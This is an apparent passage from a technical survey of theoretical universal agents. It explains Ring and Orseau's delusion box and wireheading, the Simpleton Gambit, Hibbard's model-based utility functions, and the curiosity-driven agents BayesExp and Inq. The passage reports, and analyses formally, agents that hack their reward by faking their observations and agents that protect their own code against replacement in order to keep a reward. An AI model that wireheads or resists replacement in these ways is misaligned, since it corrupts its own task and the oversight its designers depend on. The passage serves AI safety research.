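The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as a robot reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. This is usually called wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat so they could keep sending current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, calls the box "in a sense a formalization" of wireheading.

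The four agents plan in the same way and differ in what they value and when it counts.

| Agent | Utility | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept | Equally over the next m steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once | Half as much for each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Equally over the next m steps |
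| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), as for Square-KSA | Only at the step m ahead |

### Three agents that use the box

The reward-seeker can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and r its average reward if there is one and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, even if the agent earns nothing in worlds without a box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent earns the maximum in every world without a box. The first amount is larger than the second when

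P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that earns no reward, 0.67 for one with an average reward of 0.5, and 0.91 for one with an average reward of 0.9. The agent may well start using the box earlier, because the calculation assumes the best possible case for leaving it alone.

The assumption that the agent has explored enough matters more than the exact threshold. AIXI can permanently stop exploring once it has found a good enough option, so a reward-seeker might never become sure enough of the box to use it. Its lack of curiosity would then happen to keep it from deluding itself.

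The goal-seeker judges whether it has reached its goal from its observations alone, so it can program the box to show the observations that satisfy the goal. Suppose this takes 3 steps, while reaching the goal in the inner environment takes 10. Each step of delay halves the value, so using the box is worth P × 2^(−3) and reaching the goal in the inner environment is worth 2^(−10). The agent uses the box when P exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.8 per cent.

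A prediction-seeker that uses a Solomonoff predictor makes about −log₂ w mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis of weight w. If all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/1000, the agent needs only about 10 mistakes to become convinced that a box exists. If the true environment has a program of 1,000 bits, the agent could make 1,000 mistakes before learning to predict it. So the agent learns about the box long before it understands the world, and can then make the box show something perfectly predictable.

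The reward-seeker has to change only its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau say these two are more like human drug users than the reward-seeker is, because a reward-seeker with a box loses neither information nor the ability to reason.

### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

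A knowledge-seeker gains only when a percept rules out environments, and the output of a program it wrote rules out very little. Suppose four environments remain, each with a weight of 1/4. One has no box, and the other three have a box but differ in how a lamp behaves. The agent programs the box to show a 7 at every step. The first 7 rules out the environment without a box, so the surviving weight ρ(h) falls to 3/4. The other three environments all predict a 7 at every later step, so ρ(h) stays at 3/4 however long the agent watches. If it switches off the program and watches the lamp, it can rule out two more environments, which reduces ρ(h) to 1/4 and raises its utility from −0.75 to −0.25.

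Ring and Orseau argue more generally that a program sent to the box can't bring ρ(h) below the total weight of the environments that contain a box. That total is larger than the weight of the true environment, so the agent still has something to learn, which it can learn only from the inner environment. They claim only that the agent will not use the box "consistently". Using it occasionally makes sense as an experiment. In the example, the first 7 ruled out a quarter of the weight.

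They make this argument for the informed version of the agent, which knows the true environment, and expect the learning agent to eventually behave like it. Orseau's optimality theorem supports this expectation for suitable horizons, but it concerns the value the learner achieves, and two agents can achieve the same value with different actions. The environment may also contain something to learn that the agent can't learn within its horizon. An agent locked in a dark room would see nothing new with or without the box, so it would have no reason to prefer the room to the box.

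A different argument, which Ring and Orseau don't give, applies directly to the learning agent. For any plan that uses the box, a second plan could take the same actions in the inner environment, leave the box on its initial setting, and work out what the box would have shown. The inner environment doesn't receive the program as input, so it would send the same observations in both cases. Under the second plan, the agent would learn everything about the inner environment that it would under the first, and usually more. Using the box can therefore never increase what the agent expects to learn, except about the box itself.

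The argument assumes that the inner environment cannot read the program. If it could, it could contain a door that opens only while the agent is blinding itself, and a knowledge-seeker would use the box for long enough to get through the door. The argument also assumes that the agent can work out for itself whatever the box would show, which randomness or a shortage of computing power could prevent.

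### Code that the world can overwrite

So far, the agents have been in no danger while using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change it. A computer outside the world, with unlimited speed, runs whatever code is there. Each action now has a third part, the code the agent proposes for its next step, and each percept includes the code that will actually run.

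For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step when its original code is intact and 0 at every other step. It explores only because knowing the world's dangers helps it avoid them, and in some worlds it stops exploring too early. Suppose the world erases the agent's code for one step each time the agent takes action 0. After enough erasures, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it won't notice if that action later becomes harmless. This is the same proof Orseau used against AIXI, with erasure in place of a low reward.

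Ring and Orseau show that the informed reward-seeker is equivalent to this survival agent in a simple case. Only two programs can occupy the agent's place, the original reward-seeker and a "simpleton" that always takes action 0 and makes the box show a reward of 0. While its code is intact, the reward-seeker sets its own reward to 1 at each step. Once the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. If the original code lasts for 80 of the next 100 steps, the agent collects 80, the same as the survival agent would. Because the box supplies the reward, the agent only has to keep its code intact, which it can do well because it still receives information about the world.

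The equivalence depends on what the replacement program does. If the simpleton also set the reward to 1, a reward-seeker would have no reason to resist being replaced, while the survival agent would resist as hard as before. The reward-seeker protects the setting of the box, and it protects its own code only to the extent that the setting depends on that code.

Because their code is under threat, the other two users of the box need to see danger coming, but using the box hides the outside world from them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A prediction-seeker makes prediction errors whenever it looks at the world, so it has an incentive to keep using the box even when that is dangerous.

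The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since it can't choose good experiments without it. But staying intact is not enough. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a simpler agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. This agent has to survive to be surprised, because if its code is gone and it receives only predictable zeros, its predictions are never wrong. But it also gets no surprises if it stays intact and waits in a safe, familiar place. The knowledge-seeker is therefore not equivalent to a survival agent.

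Ring and Orseau add that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous". How much more timorous depends on the formula. Suppose an agent can safely ask 10 questions, each of which halves the remaining weight. It could instead enter an archive and get answers to 11 such questions in the same time. But in environments that together hold 10 per cent of the weight, the archive erases the agent's code at once, and all later percepts are zeros.

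| Plan | Square-KSA | Shannon-KSA |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and learn nothing | −1 | 0 bits |
| Ask the 10 safe questions | −0.001 | 10 bits |
| Enter the archive | −0.010 | 10.37 bits |

Square-KSA, the agent in Ring and Orseau's paper, prefers the safe questions however large the archive is, because the chance of erasure alone lowers its expected utility by 0.01. Shannon-KSA accepts a 10 per cent risk of erasure for a single extra question. If the only alternative is to wait, both agents enter the archive, while a survival agent waits forever.

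From these comparisons, Ring and Orseau conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the "best suited" of the four designs for building an artificial general intelligence, because the agent behaves as intended and does not deceive itself. This narrow sense of "suited" leaves open whether the agent would do anything people want, and how it would treat people who got in the way of its experiments.

### The Simpleton Gambit

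*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), a companion paper, had already described a further consequence of valuing survival only as a means. In that paper, the environment can read the agent's code, but only the agent can change it.

If the environment could not read its code, the agent would never need to change it. Even if a simpler program would do better, the agent could keep its own code, take the same actions as that program and get the same results. Imitation no longer works once the environment can read the code, because the environment can reward the agent for actually becoming simpler.

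Orseau and Ring turn this into an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. A trusted scientist proposes an operation that will give you eternal happiness, complete knowledge or immortality, but will make you "as intelligent as a stone". For the agents, accepting means replacing their code with a program that always takes action 0.

| Agent | What the environment offers in return | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|
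| Reward-seeking | A reward of 1 at every step | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | A goal it can't reach in any other way | Yes, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | A very predictable world | Unclear |
| Knowledge-seeking | A highly complex stream of observations | Yes |
| Survival | Nothing that would count | No |

The reward-seeker's threshold is the same as for the delusion box. With an average reward of 0.5, it accepts once it is at least 67 per cent sure that the offer is genuine. The prediction-seeker has less to gain, because it will eventually predict well anyway and may already predict well enough by the time it understands the offer.

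The knowledge-seeker accepts the offer once it has learned almost everything it can with its own code. In the environment that Orseau and Ring describe, an agent that keeps its intelligence sees only simple observations. As the agent exhausts them, ρ(h) stops falling, and soon the agent can reduce it further only by accepting the offer and giving up its intelligence to get more evidence.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the agent behaves as designed. The utility −ρ(h) depends only on which environments the record of percepts rules out, not on whether anybody can still understand the record. After the operation, the simpleton receives observations from which an intelligent agent could learn a great deal, but it learns nothing. Information gain has the same weakness if it is calculated from the percepts with Bayes' rule rather than from the current program's beliefs. An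 information-seeking agent would refuse a stream of pure noise, but it could accept one that would settle many open questions about its world.

A designer could try to exclude such bargains by counting only knowledge held by the running program. The agent's utility would then depend on its own code, which would give the agent some of the survival agent's reasons to keep that code unchanged.

### Random sources and hard computations

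In Ring and Orseau's definition, the box applies a fixed function to each observation, so it can't add randomness. If the agent's program could instead use a random source to show rolls of a fair eight-sided die, Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA would have the same reason to watch the box forever as they had to keep rolling a real die.

An agent that leaves the box alone can imagine a die roll, but an imagined roll is not a percept and adds no surprise to the record. An information-seeking agent that knows the die is fair gains nothing from a real roll or an imagined one. Ring and Orseau's conclusion therefore applies better to the information-seeking agent of 2013 than to the agent for which they argued it, provided that the 2013 agent's prior doesn't represent every roll as a hidden fact to discover.

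An agent with limited computing power can use the box in another way. Ring and Orseau's agents have unlimited power, so they know what any program they write will show, but a real agent often doesn't. It could program the box to show the digits of π from the billionth onwards and find that it can't predict them. If it gives each digit a probability of 1/10, every digit brings 3.3 bits of surprise, even though the agent wrote the program and nothing in it is random.

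Ring and Orseau don't discuss this case, and whether it counts as delusion is debatable. The digits are correct, and a mathematician might want to know them. But they carry no information about the inner environment, which the agent can't observe while it reads them. An information-seeking agent with limited computing power might avoid the digits if it treated them as noise. If it also wanted to learn mathematical facts, the digits would give it an endless supply of small discoveries. Similarly, Schmidhuber's agent could use the encryption device to make compression progress on a message it had scrambled itself. In both cases the agent can arrange to learn something it could already have worked out by thinking for longer.

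Orseau and Ring later dropped the unlimited outside computer. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they define a measure of intelligence for agents that are computed by the environment itself and so are subject to limits of time and space. Their *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) makes the agent's memory part of the environment, which can then alter it. For an agent with the utility −ρ(h), an alterable memory could serve as a second delusion box. If the utility depends on the stored record, the agent could increase its utility by writing improbable events into the record, whatever it had really observed.

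### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard's alternative keeps agents from deluding themselves without making knowledge their goal. He noted that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally", but he accepted the problem they had raised. He also thought the knowledge-seeker's utility was too specialised to be a general solution, because designers usually want an agent to do something other than seek knowledge. He illustrates his alternative with his dogs, who are out of sight and, he believes, resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs in his model of the world, and a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him because he knows it is a film.

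His agent calculates utility in two steps. It first finds the program q that best explains its history, weighing how well q fits the observations against how short it is. It then applies its utility to the states of the world that q describes. The agent can't be certain of those states, so it averages over the possible series of states z:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over all z.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a switch that moves to a random position every fourth step and stays there in between. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch's present position. If it watches the switch, it can choose correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. It can also overwrite its observation of the switch, which serves as a delusion box, but then it loses track of the real switch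 and its average falls to 0.5. Showing itself the position it hoped for doesn't help, because its model accounts for the observation being false.

In the other example, the agent has to match a variable that it can't observe directly, so it infers the value from a repeating pattern of seven states. At each step, a random event has a 1 per cent chance of disturbing the pattern. If the agent blinded itself for 100 steps, the chance that no disturbance had occurred would be only 37 per cent. Hibbard proves that the agent will not overwrite its observations, because doing so would make its estimates worse.

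The randomness is essential. In a deterministic world that it had learned perfectly, Hibbard's agent could predict every state without looking, and Hibbard concedes that it would then place no extra value on observing. A knowledge-seeker in the same position would also be indifferent to the box, since it would have nothing left to learn. In a world with randomness, Hibbard's agent has a lasting reason to watch, because it needs to know how the latest random events turned out even if they reveal nothing about the laws of its world. For example, it would keep watching a coin that its task depends on, even after learning the coin's bias, when an information-seeking agent would lose interest.

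Hibbard also asks whether his agent might rewrite its utility function to gain utility from the delusion box. He proves that it will not if the environment can neither read nor write the agent's code, the agent's discounting is constant, and the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every change by its present utility function, and a future self with different goals does worse by that standard. The result also holds for utilities that are not defined on a model. It is consistent with the Simpleton Gambit, which works only because the environment can read the agent's code and reward the agent for changing it.

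Similarly, Everitt and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges the future by its current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether such arguments apply to agents that are part of their environment.

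The main drawback of Hibbard's approach is that the designer must describe something in a model that doesn't exist yet. If the utility is "1 when John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find John Smith and his health somewhere in the program it has learned. The description may match nothing, or more than one thing. Hibbard therefore expects the approach to fail in arbitrary environments but to work in the physical world, which designers know a good deal about. His evidence is two small examples, and he says he has no proof for a broad class of agents. A knowledge-seeker needs no such description because its utility refers only to its own hypotheses, which also means that nobody can give it a task.

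The approach also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. If it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while drying its hair. The reply is fair, but errors about the box could be harder to correct than errors about a pistol, because an agent that wrongly believed its altered observations were real would keep receiving evidence that all was well. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reviewed the proposed remedies and concluded that wireheading in self-improving agents above a certain capacity was still unsolved.

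Hibbard's agent has to learn its model before it can pursue its task. It follows a training utility, meant only to make it learn, until some step M, and then switches to the utility its designers intended. If the world is too large to learn all at once, he suggests mixing the two utilities or alternating between them. Hibbard does not specify the training utility, but information gain would be a natural choice. The agent would then explore out of curiosity during training, and later keep observing because its task required it.

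## Reward-seeking agents with curiosity added

Hibbard's agent explores during training and then turns to its task. No fixed training period would be enough for AIXI, because in some worlds a better option appears only after AIXI has stopped looking. To do well in every computable world, a reward-seeker must keep exploring throughout its life, but rarely enough that it still collects nearly all the reward it could. Two agents do this using ideas from the information-seeking agent. BayesExp explores in bursts, and Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Both sometimes explore even when they expect to lose reward, so it is disputed whether their curiosity is rational.

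### BayesExp explores in bursts

In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter had built a weakly optimal agent for deterministic worlds. It acts as if the first environment on its list that still fits the history were the true one, and it explores in bursts. Two years later Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, his doctoral thesis, extended the idea to worlds that involve chance. His agent, BayesExp, keeps track of two values, the highest expected reward and the highest expected information gain. It also has a threshold εₜ that shrinks towards zero as it ages. Whenever it is free to choose, it goes through these steps:

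1. It works out its effective horizon H, the number of steps that hold all but a share εₜ of the remaining discount weight.
2. If some plan for the next H steps has an expected information gain above εₜ, it follows the information-seeking policy for all H steps.
3. Otherwise it takes one step of AIXI's policy and starts again.

Suppose a red button always gives a reward of 1/2. A blue button either always gives 1, with probability 0.01, or always gives 0. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Pressing red forever gives a weighted average reward of 0.5. Trying blue once and then keeping to the better button gives an expected 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.4555, so AIXI never tries blue.

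BayesExp does press blue. One press settles the question and has an expected information gain of 0.0808 bits. With a threshold of 1/√t, the agent behaves as follows:

| Step | Threshold | Best expected gain | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.0808 | Press red |
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.0808 | Press red |
| 154 | 0.0806 | 0.0808 | Explore for 24 steps |
| 178 | 0.0750 | 0 | Press the better button |

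The agent learns something from only one of the 24 exploratory steps. During the other 23, every action has an information gain of zero, but the algorithm has no rule for ending a burst early. The agent loses between 0.5 and 12 units of reward in the burst if blue turns out to be worthless, depending on how it breaks ties, but gets twice as much reward from then on if blue does give reward.

A smaller chance that blue gives a reward delays the experiment but doesn't prevent it. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, BayesExp would try blue at about step 7,700, and with a chance of 1 in 10,000, at about step 461,000.

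### Why the average loss disappears

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including noisy ones, so its average shortfall goes to zero. Leike and Hutter outline Lattimore's proof in three parts. The numbers below illustrate the argument and do not come from them.

BayesExp seeks reward only when no plan within its horizon has an expected information gain above εₜ. As with the information-seeking agent, a gain this low means that its predictions for all these plans are nearly right. At step 1,000,000 the threshold is 0.001, which again keeps the errors below 3 percentage points if the true environment has a weight of 1/2. The agent's estimate of any policy's value is then off by less than 0.028, so the policy it thinks best is at most 0.055 worse than the policy that is actually best. This gap shrinks as the threshold does.

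The second part shows that the share of the agent's life spent in bursts shrinks towards zero. Each burst starts with an expected gain above εₜ, and the agent's total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. If that entropy is 10 bits, the agent can start at most 10/εₜ bursts on average by step t. By step 100 million this allows 100,000 bursts of at most 88 steps each, or 8.8 per cent of the agent's life. By step 10 billion the limit is 1.1 per cent.

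The third part combines these. The shortfall is small on most reward-seeking steps. It can be large during a burst, and also just before one, because the policy's value includes the coming burst. But these steps become so rare that they no longer affect the average.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also explains that bursts are rare because a prior with finite entropy contains a limited amount of information. Leike and Hutter need a further argument because they use the universal prior, which has infinite entropy.

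The count does explain the condition on discounting. The share of time spent exploring is at most the prior's entropy times H/(t·εₜ), where H is the effective horizon at step t and εₜ is the threshold for exploring. Leike and Hutter therefore require a threshold for which H/(t·εₜ) goes to zero. Such a threshold exists if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition because its horizon is constant. Weights of e^(−√t)/√t also meet it, although their horizon grows. The horizon for 99 per cent of the weight is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step 1,000,000.

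Weights of 1/t² do not meet the condition. An agent that starts exploring at step 1,000 for a 99 per cent horizon is still exploring at step 100,000, and by then this single burst has taken up 99 per cent of its life. Lattimore proved that no policy is weakly optimal unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

### Inq explores at random

BayesExp is not strongly asymptotically optimal. During each burst of exploration, the agent ignores reward for a whole effective horizon, so its value can drop sharply no matter how old the agent is. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), which avoids these drops.

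Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step Inq may begin one, or take the next action of one that it could have begun k steps earlier. The probability of each of these choices is

the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × the expected information gain of the expedition,

where η is a constant that sets how curious the agent is. With the remaining probability, Inq does what AIXI would do.

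The first term is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It is 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for each of the two stages of a two-step expedition, and 1/36 for each of the three stages of a three-step one. Below the cap, the probability depends on the information gain. With η = 1 and gain in bits, the one-step expedition to the blue button has a probability of 0.081 from the first step, so Inq tries blue within about 12 steps on average. BayesExp waited until step 154, but a different threshold or η could reverse the order.

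Randomness helps because the agent never permanently stops searching. The impossibility proof for deterministic agents uses a world where the reward lies behind a long search that the agent has stopped making. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can expect to explore about 14 times in its first million steps and infinitely many times over its life, while the expected loss from exploring at any one step approaches zero.

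A fixed schedule of this kind fails when the search needs several steps in a row. Two exploratory steps in succession have a probability of about 1/t², and the sum of 1/t² over all t is finite, so with probability one the agent makes only finitely many such pairs. Inq's exploration probabilities depend instead on how much remains to be learned. As long as an expedition offers at least some fixed gain in information, Inq's chance of completing it stays above a fixed minimum, so Inq eventually completes it. A finite-entropy prior limits the total information Inq can expect to gain, so the gain from expeditions of every length must fall to zero. As it does, Inq becomes able to predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, and it almost stops exploring.

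Cohen, Catt and Hutter make the entropy finite by replacing the universal weights 2^(−K) with weights proportional to 2^(−K(1 + ε)) for a small ε. They also assume a bounded horizon, because an agent with a growing horizon might need longer predictions before it had learned to make them. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard in all computable environments.

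The guarantee allows very slow learning. Inq doesn't commit to an expedition, so it chooses each step separately. At the cap, it follows a ten-step expedition with probability 1/1,100 at each step and completes it with probability of about 4 × 10^(−31), unless its other choices happen to produce the same actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter accept this inefficiency because an agent that always finished its long expeditions would have the same repeated drops in value as BayesExp.

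Lattimore and Hutter's *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014) studies sample complexity, the number of steps on which an agent falls short of the best value by more than a chosen margin. It shows that carefully combining the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy achieves the best possible worst-case bounds for a very general class of environments, and that the combined policy adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case.

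### Inq in the maze

Cohen, Catt and Hutter compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in the *AIXIjs* gridworld. Thompson sampling is a third way to keep a reward-seeker exploring. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that this agent's expected shortfall goes to zero. The agent never calculates an information gain, but it keeps testing every environment it still considers possible. In the example with two buttons, one draw in 100 would make it press blue.

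Each agent's results are averages over 50 runs. The three agents performed about equally well in a 10 × 10 maze. In a 20 × 20 maze, Inq and BayesExp still performed about equally well, and both beat Thompson sampling. The agents planned only six steps ahead, and in the larger maze the Thompson sampler often drew an environment whose dispenser was beyond that range. When it expected no reward within six steps, it moved at random, whereas the curious agents still had a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tiles.

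The result supports curiosity as a guide when rewards are out of sight, but it can't show any benefit from Inq's stronger guarantee. BayesExp did as well as Inq, and a maze has no features that appear only after a million steps. The planner also looked only six steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps carry only 6 per cent of the remaining weight, so the planner ignored most of the future that the agents were supposed to value. Thompson sampling might have done better with longer plans.

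Simpler methods also work in many environments. In worlds that keep returning to the same states, an agent can learn enough by choosing a random action now and then, which researchers call ε-greedy exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that this is not enough where every situation is new, as in a conversation that never returns to an earlier point. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) nevertheless gives a guarantee for ε-greedy exploration in Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the value of its own actions and picks the one with the highest value. With a constant rate of random actions, the agent eventually comes within some margin of the best value. The margin depends on the rate and never reaches zero, because the agent keeps making random moves after it has nothing left to learn, whereas BayesExp and Inq use information gain to determine when to stop exploring.

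### What a computer could approach

None of these agents can run on a computer if they use the universal prior. The arithmetical hierarchy measures how far they are from being computable. Its lowest level contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve. The next level contains the limit computable problems, for which a program can produce a series of answers that converges on the right one. One level higher, producing such a series requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

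Leike and Hutter proved that, for finite horizons, the best attainable value of a knowledge-seeking agent is limit computable for both entropy and information gain. Choosing the best action is harder, because two actions may have the same value. If both are worth exactly 1 bit, a program's successive estimates might be 0.90 and 0.92, then 0.95 and 0.94, then 0.97 and 0.98. The action with the higher estimate changes each time and may keep changing forever. If the program switches only when the other action leads by more than 0.1 bits, its choice eventually settles on an action that is at most 0.1 bits worse than the best.

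This is why near-optimal policies are limit computable, while Leike and Hutter could prove only a bound one level higher for exactly optimal ones. BayesExp needs exactly optimal policies for both reward and information, so they don't expect it to be limit computable.

Leike and Hutter's variant of BayesExp replaces both policies with approximations. On reward-seeking steps, its policy comes within 2^(−t) of the best value, an error that soon becomes negligible. During a burst, its policy comes within εₜ/2 of the best information gain. Since a burst begins only when the best gain is above εₜ, the agent still expects to gain at least εₜ/2, and the number of possible bursts at most doubles. Leike and Hutter prove that this variant is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

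The result is less useful for building the agent than it seems. A program could keep improving its choice of the next action and would eventually reach a final choice, but nobody could tell when it had. A machine with a deadline would have to act on a provisional answer, and the theorem doesn't cover a machine that does so at every step.

No faster method could close this gap. Suppose an agent's policy is an ordinary program that always gives an answer. A world could run the same program, predict which of two actions the agent will take, and give a reward of 1 only for the other. That world is computable, yet the agent gets no reward in it, while another policy would get 1 at every step. If the agent chooses at random, the world can reward whichever action is less likely, and the agent gets about half the reward at most. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for deterministic policies, and Cohen,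 Catt and Hutter note that it extends to random ones. The argument doesn't apply to a limit-computable agent, because such a world could never determine for certain what the agent will do.

Anyone building Inq therefore has to exclude some possible environments. Inq is computable if it considers only finitely many computable environments, as it did in the mazes, and its guarantee then holds whenever the true environment is one of them.

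### Is the added exploration rational?

AIXI already explores when it expects exploration to increase its reward, and one view is that it should explore no more than that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Orseau and Hutter, restates this view. The report notes that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough, and contrasts this with bonuses that reward novelty or high entropy whether or not the result is useful.

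In their account, AIXI is optimal because no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. In the two-button example, if blue gives reward in only one of 100 equally likely worlds, AIXI's value is 0.5 in all of them. An agent that tries blue once has a value of 1 in that one world and 0.45 in the other 99, an average of 0.4555. BayesExp tries blue at step 154, although nothing about the buttons has changed since step 1 and, by its own estimate, it gives up reward by doing so.

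Asymptotic optimality applies to each world separately and ignores temporary losses. By that standard AIXI fails in the lucky world, where it forever earns half of what it could, while the explorer's losses in the other 99 don't count. The two standards differ on whether a small chance of a permanent gain is worth a near-certain temporary loss. For an agent that discounts the future geometrically, the answer is in effect no, because rewards far in the future count for very little.

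A more patient AIXI would explore more. With a discount factor of 0.9, it tries blue only if the chance that blue gives a reward is above 1 in 11. With 0.99, the threshold falls to 1 in 101, so it would try blue in the example without any added curiosity. But for any fixed discount factor, it won't try blue if the chance is small enough. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which makes an agent start exploiting as soon as possible and so keep the biases of its prior.

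The best argument for adding exploration is that the prior may not deserve so much trust. The figure of 1 in 100 depends partly on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and under a dogmatic prior AIXI can follow a terrible policy while maximising its expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues also recommend adding an exploration component, such as Thompson sampling, to remedy bad priors. BayesExp calculates its information gain from the same prior, so a bad prior can still delay its experiments for a very long time, though it can't prevent them forever. If the prior gave blue a chance of one in a million, BayesExp would first try it after about two billion steps.

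The objection about usefulness is harder to answer. Because BayesExp explores for information gain, it ignores noise, but it still pursues facts that have no bearing on reward. If a screen offered the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, one bit at a time, BayesExp would read them all before returning to the red button, and would lose 500 units of reward. AIXI wouldn't read any. The loss is finite, so it doesn't affect the guarantee, but an agent with a task would do better to seek only information that could change its decisions.

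Added exploration therefore helps protect an agent against a bad prior, but the risk depends on how much harm a failed experiment can do. In the button example, the agent loses at most 12 units. Leike and Hutter warn that in other worlds BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

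## Irreversible traps: what the guarantee covers

A failed experiment can leave an agent stuck in a place where it has nothing more to learn. Orseau and colleagues claim that their 2013 information-seeking agent "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps". This holds if the agent recognises the trap and still has something to learn elsewhere. If the agent only suspects a trap, it weighs the risk against what it could learn, and it may well go in once it has little left to learn outside.

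### A door that may be a trap

An agent in a trap can learn nothing more, so every plan that starts there has an expected gain of 0 bits. An agent that is sure a door leads to a trap stays out if it can still learn something outside. Confinement alone does not make a place a trap, so an archive that the agent could never leave would not be one while there were pages left to read. A sealed room containing only a fair eight-sided die would be a trap, although a Shannon-KSA would choose to be locked in there for the 3 bits per roll.

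Usually the agent is not sure whether something is a trap. In a made-up example, it believes that a door has a 0.9 probability of being a trap and otherwise leads to a place where it can learn 0.2 bits a step. Staying outside yields 0.1 bits a step. The first percept behind the door reveals which kind of door it is, for an expected gain of 0.469 bits, even though the door is probably a trap. With ten steps left, the agent can compare three plans.

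| Plan | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|
| Enter now | 0.469 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.2 = 0.649 |
| Never enter | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Enter at the last step | 9 × 0.1 + 0.469 = 1.369 |

An agent with a fixed end date works outside for nine steps and then jumps. By then a trap no longer matters to it, because it doesn't count what happens after the end date. If the world goes on after that date, the agent will be stuck nine times out of ten.

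At every step, an agent with a moving horizon calculates that the best plan is to enter nine steps from now, so it never enters. The same procrastination kept an agent from ever opening a sealed box, but here it keeps the agent out of danger.

That protection lasts only as long as there is enough to learn outside. If the prior has an entropy of 50 bits, the agent can't expect to learn more than 50 bits in total, and at 0.1 bits a step it would use them up in 500 steps. By waiting one step to enter the door, the agent gains whatever the outside yields and loses 0.02 bits, which is the 10 per cent chance of a good door times the 0.2 bits behind it. Both agents therefore enter at once when the outside yields less than 0.02 bits a step. The 0.469 bits don't affect the timing, because the agent gets them whenever it enters.

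Discounting makes the agent less patient. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, with no end date, the agent enters when the outside yields less than about 0.065 bits a step. With a factor of 0.8, it enters immediately, even though the outside still yields 0.1 bits.

A higher probability of a trap delays the agent's entry but doesn't prevent it. If the probability is 0.999, the agent with a moving horizon waits until staying outside yields less than 0.0002 bits per step.

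Sometimes there is no best time to enter. Suppose even a good door has nothing behind it to learn except that it is good, and the outside yields 1/2 a bit, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. An agent with no end date and no discounting always gains something by staying outside one more step, and loses nothing by entering later. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar case to show that some utility functions have no optimal policy. In their example, a single action earns 1 − 1/t if the agent first takes it at step t.

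Strong asymptotic optimality does not rule out the jump either, since an agent counts as optimal once it is trapped. A knowledge-seeker meets the standard whether it has learned everything or is locked in an empty room, because in both cases it has nothing left to learn.

### Why an optimal agent tries everything

Many results about reinforcement learning assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can undo every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter drop this assumption. They prove that, given an assumption about the true environment, a reward-seeker guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability one.

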